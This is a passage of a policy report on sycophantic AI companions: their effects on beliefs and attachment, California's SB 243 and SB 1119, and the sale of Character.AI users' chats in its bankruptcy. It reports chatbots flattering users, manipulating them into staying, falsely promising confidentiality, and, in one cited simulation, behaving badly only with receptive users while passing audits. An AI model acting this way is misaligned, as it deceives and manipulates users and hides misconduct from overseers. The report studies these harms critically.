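Experiments on political opinions suggest that selection matters for real people too. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 Americans talk briefly to chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 1,083 people in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o, or cats and dogs in a comparison group. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views and question another's, and gave it no instructions for a third. A second experiment covered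 abortion, immigration and healthcare.

People who talked to an agreeing chatbot became more certain of their opinions and held more extreme ones, while those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot became less certain and more moderate. Participants consistently preferred the agreeing chatbot and chose to talk to it.

### Can a chatbot correct someone?

The disagreeing chatbots are evidence that chatbots can weaken opinions as well as strengthen them. Rathje and colleagues also cite earlier findings that chatbots can persuade people. Chatbots have some advantages when correcting people. They can respond to the particular reason someone gives for a belief, they don't lose their temper, and people fear their judgement less than another person's.

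But gun control is partly a question of values, so becoming less certain about it isn't the same as correcting a false belief. Someone who was right could also become less certain after talking to a chatbot told to disagree. To show that a chatbot corrects false beliefs without weakening true ones, researchers would need to use claims with known answers, include people who hold true beliefs as well as people who hold false ones, and ask them again some weeks later.

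People also have to be willing to listen to a chatbot that disagrees with them, which is harder if they think it is biased, as Rathje and colleagues' participants did. A company that tuned its chatbot for return visits would have little reason to offer one that disagrees, even if it corrected mistakes better.

### Do people believe what affirms them?

People may believe a claim more readily when it makes them feel recognised. If a chatbot has just told a woman that she is perceptive, she may be less inclined to question what it says next. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that people who get constant praise from AI may come to disregard information that contradicts it. Experiments only partly support this argument.

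The best evidence comes from Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, with 1,183 people. Some of the agreeing chatbots offered facts that supported the person's opinion, and others only validated it. In these short conversations, the one-sided facts were the main reason opinions became more extreme, while people's enjoyment came mainly from the validation.

Affirmation could still affect beliefs indirectly. People choose the chatbot they enjoy, and if that chatbot also gives them one-sided facts, they will see more of those facts. Over months, this could change their beliefs a good deal, even if praise did not make any claim more convincing. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that endorsed their side of a quarrel. But nobody in these experiments used the chatbots for months, so the long-term effect is an inference.

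Studies of feeds offer similar hints. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' first experiment, people with the strongest views clicked on articles from their own position about one and a half times as often as expected by chance, and centrists about twice as often. The people Milli and colleagues surveyed wanted fewer attacks on their own side but not fewer on the other. Both results suggest that people prefer information that favours their group, though neither shows that they believe it more. Some may have clicked on familiar sources because they had found them reliable.

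Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone the same mix of true and false claims, and randomly choosing who first reads a message that recognises something about them. A teacher's message might mention how much patience the job takes. If the message made people believe false claims more, without helping them recognise true ones, feeling recognised would have lowered the quality of what they believed. Repeating the test with a pleasant but impersonal message would show whether recognition or just a good mood caused the effect.

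### Other people's claims, and claims written for one reader

A feed normally selects from what people have written and doesn't write claims itself. It can give a false claim a huge audience, but those readers can object publicly. Their objections are useful, though ranking affects which ones people see. If the man posted his three favourable studies, a stranger might reply with a fourth that found no effect. The stranger might also call him an idiot, and based on the 2023 evidence, an engagement-ranked feed would favour the angrier reply.

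A chatbot writes its answer for one person, and usually nobody else reads it. If it makes up a study or leaves one out, usually only that person can object, and someone who already believes the claim is the least likely to notice the problem. The warm models were also more likely to make mistakes when the user stated a false belief, which is when a second reader would be most useful.

Researchers also find it harder to see what chatbots tell people than what feeds show them. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, and Milli and colleagues compared a ranked feed with posts from the same accounts in time order. A private conversation has no ready-made comparison like time order, so researchers have to write a neutral or disagreeing version themselves, and the results depend partly on how they write it.

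However, a chatbot can supply the missing evidence on request. The man could ask for the studies that found no effect and read about them right away, whereas on a feed he would have to wait for someone to post them. This helps only if he suspects that something is missing and the chatbot answers accurately even though he hopes the diet works.

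## Which changes to design and law have been tried, and do they work?

Researchers have tested few of the remedies that companies and lawmakers have adopted for AI companions. The best evidence supports making chatbots less relationship-seeking. The evidence is much weaker for reminding people that they are talking to an AI, although this is one of the first things lawmakers required. From July 2027, California will go further for children by restricting flattery, simulated romance and long sessions, but it won't stop companies from training chatbots to increase use.

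### Changing what companies reward

A company could train its chatbot to earn good ratings from people weeks later, when they say whether they are glad of the time they spent with it. After an update in April 2025 made its chatbot sycophantic, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. No company seems to have published a trial comparing a chatbot trained this way with one trained on immediate ratings. In experiments on feeds, other ways of ranking posts have slightly reduced partisan hostility.

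Companies could also make a less relationship-seeking chatbot the default. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots caused attachment to grow while enjoyment fell in one extra person for every 23 users. If that held more widely, switching a million people to a relationship-avoiding chatbot would prevent about 43,000 such cases in a month, but about 210,000 people would still show the pattern.

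Another proposal is to give relationships with companions a happy ending, which Knox and colleagues suggest might make it easier for people to leave, though they haven't tested it. They point out that a companion can last indefinitely, which leaves users with no natural moment to stop. They also quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died if children neglected them, which upset the children. But some that were looked after well had a happy ending, in which they grew up, found a partner and left home.

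### Reminders to stop, and reminders that it is an AI

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Character.AI's customers typically spent about two hours a day on the platform, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). A user who spent that long would stop before the first reminder appeared.

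A user who sees the reminder and says goodbye may then get one of the manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues found on most of the companion apps they tested. A break reminder will do little if the chatbot can then persuade the user to stay.

Blocking people's access to AI may work better than suggesting that they stop using it. ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when Zhao and colleagues blocked their AI assistants, but most had used them for work, so the trial provides little evidence about notices that people can dismiss while talking to a companion.

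Reminders that a chatbot is an AI can fail because most users already know this. In Sahandi and Banks's survey, even the users closest to their chatbots were on average undecided about whether the chatbots could have feelings. Reminders also may not protect people who take them in, since Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI-written didn't reduce its influence.

Such reminders could even hurt users. People feel less heard when they believe a reply comes from an AI, so a reminder might take some comfort away from someone who has nobody else to talk to. This is an inference from experiments that labelled single replies, and no participant had a long attachment to the chatbot. Repeated reminders might upset attached users more, or those users might stop noticing them.

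Chatbot prompts to contact other people seem more promising, because texting a classmate made Li's students less lonely, while texting a supportive chatbot did not. But those students had been given a classmate to text, whereas if a chatbot tells a woman to ring her sister, the sister may not answer. Researchers could add such prompts to the chatbots of randomly chosen users and count how often those users then saw or called someone.

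### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it seems to cover general-purpose chatbots that people also confide in.

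For adults, SB 243 requires little. The company must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and it must have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier draft of the California law would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The clause covered users of all ages and was still in the bill when it reached the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which listed two technology trade groups among the bill's opponents. The enacted law doesn't include the clause.

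Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), which would have kept children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm, such as encouraging violence or self-harm. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's group that had sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure together. They dropped it after child safety groups and others objected, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

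On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill. Newsom also signed AB 1709, which concerns feeds, the same day.

| California measure | Whom it covers | Notices and crisis protocols | Limits on keeping people engaged |
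|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, earlier draft | All users | AI notice at the start and every three hours | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use |
| SB 243, as enacted | All users, with extra rules for known minors | AI notice where people might be misled; crisis protocol; break reminders for known minors | None |
| SB 1119 | Under-18s | Repeated AI notices; crisis protocol | Default time limits; notifications off by default; measures against flattery and discouraging breaks |
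| AB 1709 | Under-16s on social media | – | No "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, or no under-16s |

SB 1119 most closely addresses the practices this research has examined. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The same requirement covers claims that the chatbot understands the child because of a special relationship between them, which comes close to banning false claims of recognition.

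SB 1119 regulates what the chatbot does, but a company may still train it by rewarding return visits. Such training can produce tactics that the law doesn't list. For example, the law covers discouraging a child from taking breaks, but a court might not apply that to a chatbot that hints at a secret as the child leaves, without telling the child to stay.

Independent auditors will check whether companies comply, but they may also miss problems. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot trained on user feedback learned to behave badly only with the few users who rewarded that behaviour, and it scored normally on standard tests. An auditor posing as a handful of ordinary children could easily find nothing wrong. Examining what the company rewarded in training, as well as what the chatbot said, would help.

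SB 1119 may also leave companies with no duty to send break reminders to known minors for six months, unless another law requires them. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the reminders, and California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the next year. The main duties that replace those rules begin on 1 July 2027.

New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, required crisis protocols and regular reminders, for adults as well as children, that the companion isn't human. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement, but the inquiry doesn't itself restrict them. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a chatbot's training as well as its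 words, but a regulator would have to show significant harm, and most trials have found small average effects.

### Do California's limits fit the evidence?

Some of SB 1119's limits have better support than others. The rules against simulated emotion and special relationships fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that relationship-seeking chatbots increase attachment without improving emotional or social health. The rule against excessive flattery fits experiments in which people were more convinced they were right after endorsing replies than after critical ones.

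The case for the time limits is weaker. By default, children will be limited to chatting for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Character.AI's customers averaged about two hours a day, so the limit would affect many heavy users. But nobody in the trial by MIT and OpenAI averaged more than 28 minutes a day, and although time spent chatting was linked to dependence, either could have caused the other. Participants in the French trial became lonelier after being asked to have just one personal conversation a day. If short conversations can make people lonelier, a two-hour limit would not address most of the problem.

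SB 1119 also switches off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, with an exception for older teenagers if the company has effective safeguards. Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to most of their results. But lawmakers also wanted the rule because a chatbot's safety measures might weaken as it built on earlier conversations about dangerous subjects.

Nearly all of these experiments recruited adults, but California's strictest rules cover children. Children may be easier to influence, which would strengthen the case for the rules, but researchers can't tell from trials on adults how large the effect would be on a thirteen-year-old. Once the rules apply, researchers could compare Californian teenagers with similar teenagers in other states, though this wouldn't work if companies changed their products everywhere.

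### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI faced lawsuits and bankruptcy before most of these rules were in place. The company, founded by former Google researchers in 2021, lets users create chatbot characters that other people can talk to. At least seven families have sued it, alleging that its chatbot contributed to users' suicides or harmed their mental health. Smalley reports that these lawsuits hastened its financial decline.

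In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called this more conservative than what its peers had done. The restriction is also much blunter than a break reminder. We can't tell whether it worked without knowing what the teenagers did instead, since some may have called a friend and others opened ChatGPT.

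The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell or license nearly everything it owned, including users' conversations, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Some users had told characters that posed as therapists and doctors about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

Users had some reason to think that what they told the chatbots was private. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted a Character.AI chatbot that described itself as "a safe, confidential space". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes another that posed as a therapist and promised testers from consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". But Character.AI's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold. It had last updated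 the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer.

A notice that the chatbot is an AI wouldn't have corrected this, because a person can know she is talking to software and still believe its promise to keep a secret. SB 1119's long list of things a chatbot must not do to a child doesn't include promising confidentiality, although it does forbid companies to sell children's personal information from chats.

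On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the bidder whose offer others would have to beat. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that naming the backer would reveal its investment strategy. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the $10 million contract required a court order letting Character.AI transfer users' chats to the buyer without asking them again, and that its privacy assurances would lapse once the sale closed.

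Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected on 23 November to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would not have had to follow the old privacy policy or delete anyone's data on request, and could have resold the chats. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

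Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of more than $32 million, the company announced on 2 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The price includes the brand, apps and AI models, and comes to about $1.50 for each US account. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court still has to approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

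Under the new terms, the buyer will not receive accounts belonging to under-18s. This meets one of the coalition's main demands, but it may leave out many people who confided in Character.AI as children. The attorneys general had asked for protection for chats that people wrote as minors. Someone who is 19 now and told a character about an eating disorder at 16 presumably has an adult account, so those chats seem likely to go to the buyer. The chats of a 14-year-old who registered with a false age that the company never caught also seem likely to go to the buyer.

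### Who keeps the secrets when a company fails?

Character.AI said that the chats were being moved so that people could keep their accounts and characters, not sold to a data buyer. Keeping them benefits some users. People grieved when Replika's update and the retirement of GPT-4o changed or removed their companions. If a court ordered Character.AI to delete everything, the order would protect what people had confided, but it would also end their companions.

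Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before a company sells their data. This would work well for people who tried the app twice and forgot about it, since their chats would not be transferred. The choice is harder for people who talk to a companion every night, because refusing would mean losing it, and they might agree to terms they would reject from any other business.

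Letting people download their chats before the sale would help only partly, because a companion's manner comes from the model as well as from past conversations. One ChatGPT user said that Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Removing names from the chats wouldn't make them safe to sell. Saubestre warns that months of detailed conversation can identify a person even when the chats are supposed to be anonymous.

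Consent also leaves out the people users talk about. If the woman had told a Character.AI character about the quarrel, the buyer would get what she said about her sister's temper, marriage and drinking. The sister never agreed to any privacy policy and would have no account from which to object.

### Protecting users and respecting their choices

Many people who work on technology policy think companions will do more harm than good. In *AI Companions*, Polgar and Ferentinos report an informal survey of 108 people connected with the non-profit network All Tech Is Human. Over the next ten years, 45% expected companions to have a net negative effect on society and 14% a net positive one. But some respondents wrote that a companion had made them feel less alone or more understood, and others thought companions could help people who were isolated, disabled or unable to get mental health care.

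These users have a strong argument about respect. A regulator who removes a woman's AI companion for her own good, over her objection, has decided that her judgement doesn't count. The #Keep4o users who complained that OpenAI had given them no choice were making much the same argument.

But people can be wrong about whether a companion helps them. Participants in the French trial enjoyed their conversations and still ended up lonelier. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves the user worse off than she would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. A widower might therefore be better off with his companion than alone, and still be harmed by the way it makes him feel guilty for going to bed. A company could stop the companion from making him feel guilty without taking it away from him.

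SB 1119's rules for children can affect adults too, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children, including the default two-hour limit. An adult who wanted to talk for longer would first have to let the company know she was an adult, which is a lot to ask of people who came to a chatbot because they felt safe from other people's judgement.

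Restrictions on feeds raise the same dispute about teenagers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto AB 1709, arguing that it defined "addictive features" so broadly that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences". The student who found other Mexican Americans with poor Spanish on TikTok did so through the same personalised feed that keeps people scrolling. A law against autoplay would not necessarily prevent such experiences, but a platform may find it cheaper to exclude younger teenagers than to build them a different product.

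For adults, the case for regulation is strongest where a company uses a tactic that its users would not choose. A woman might reasonably want a companion that tells her it missed her, which an adjustable setting would allow, but it is hard to see why she would want one that hints at a secret whenever she tries to leave. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, that hint kept people in the conversation longer without making them expect to enjoy it more.
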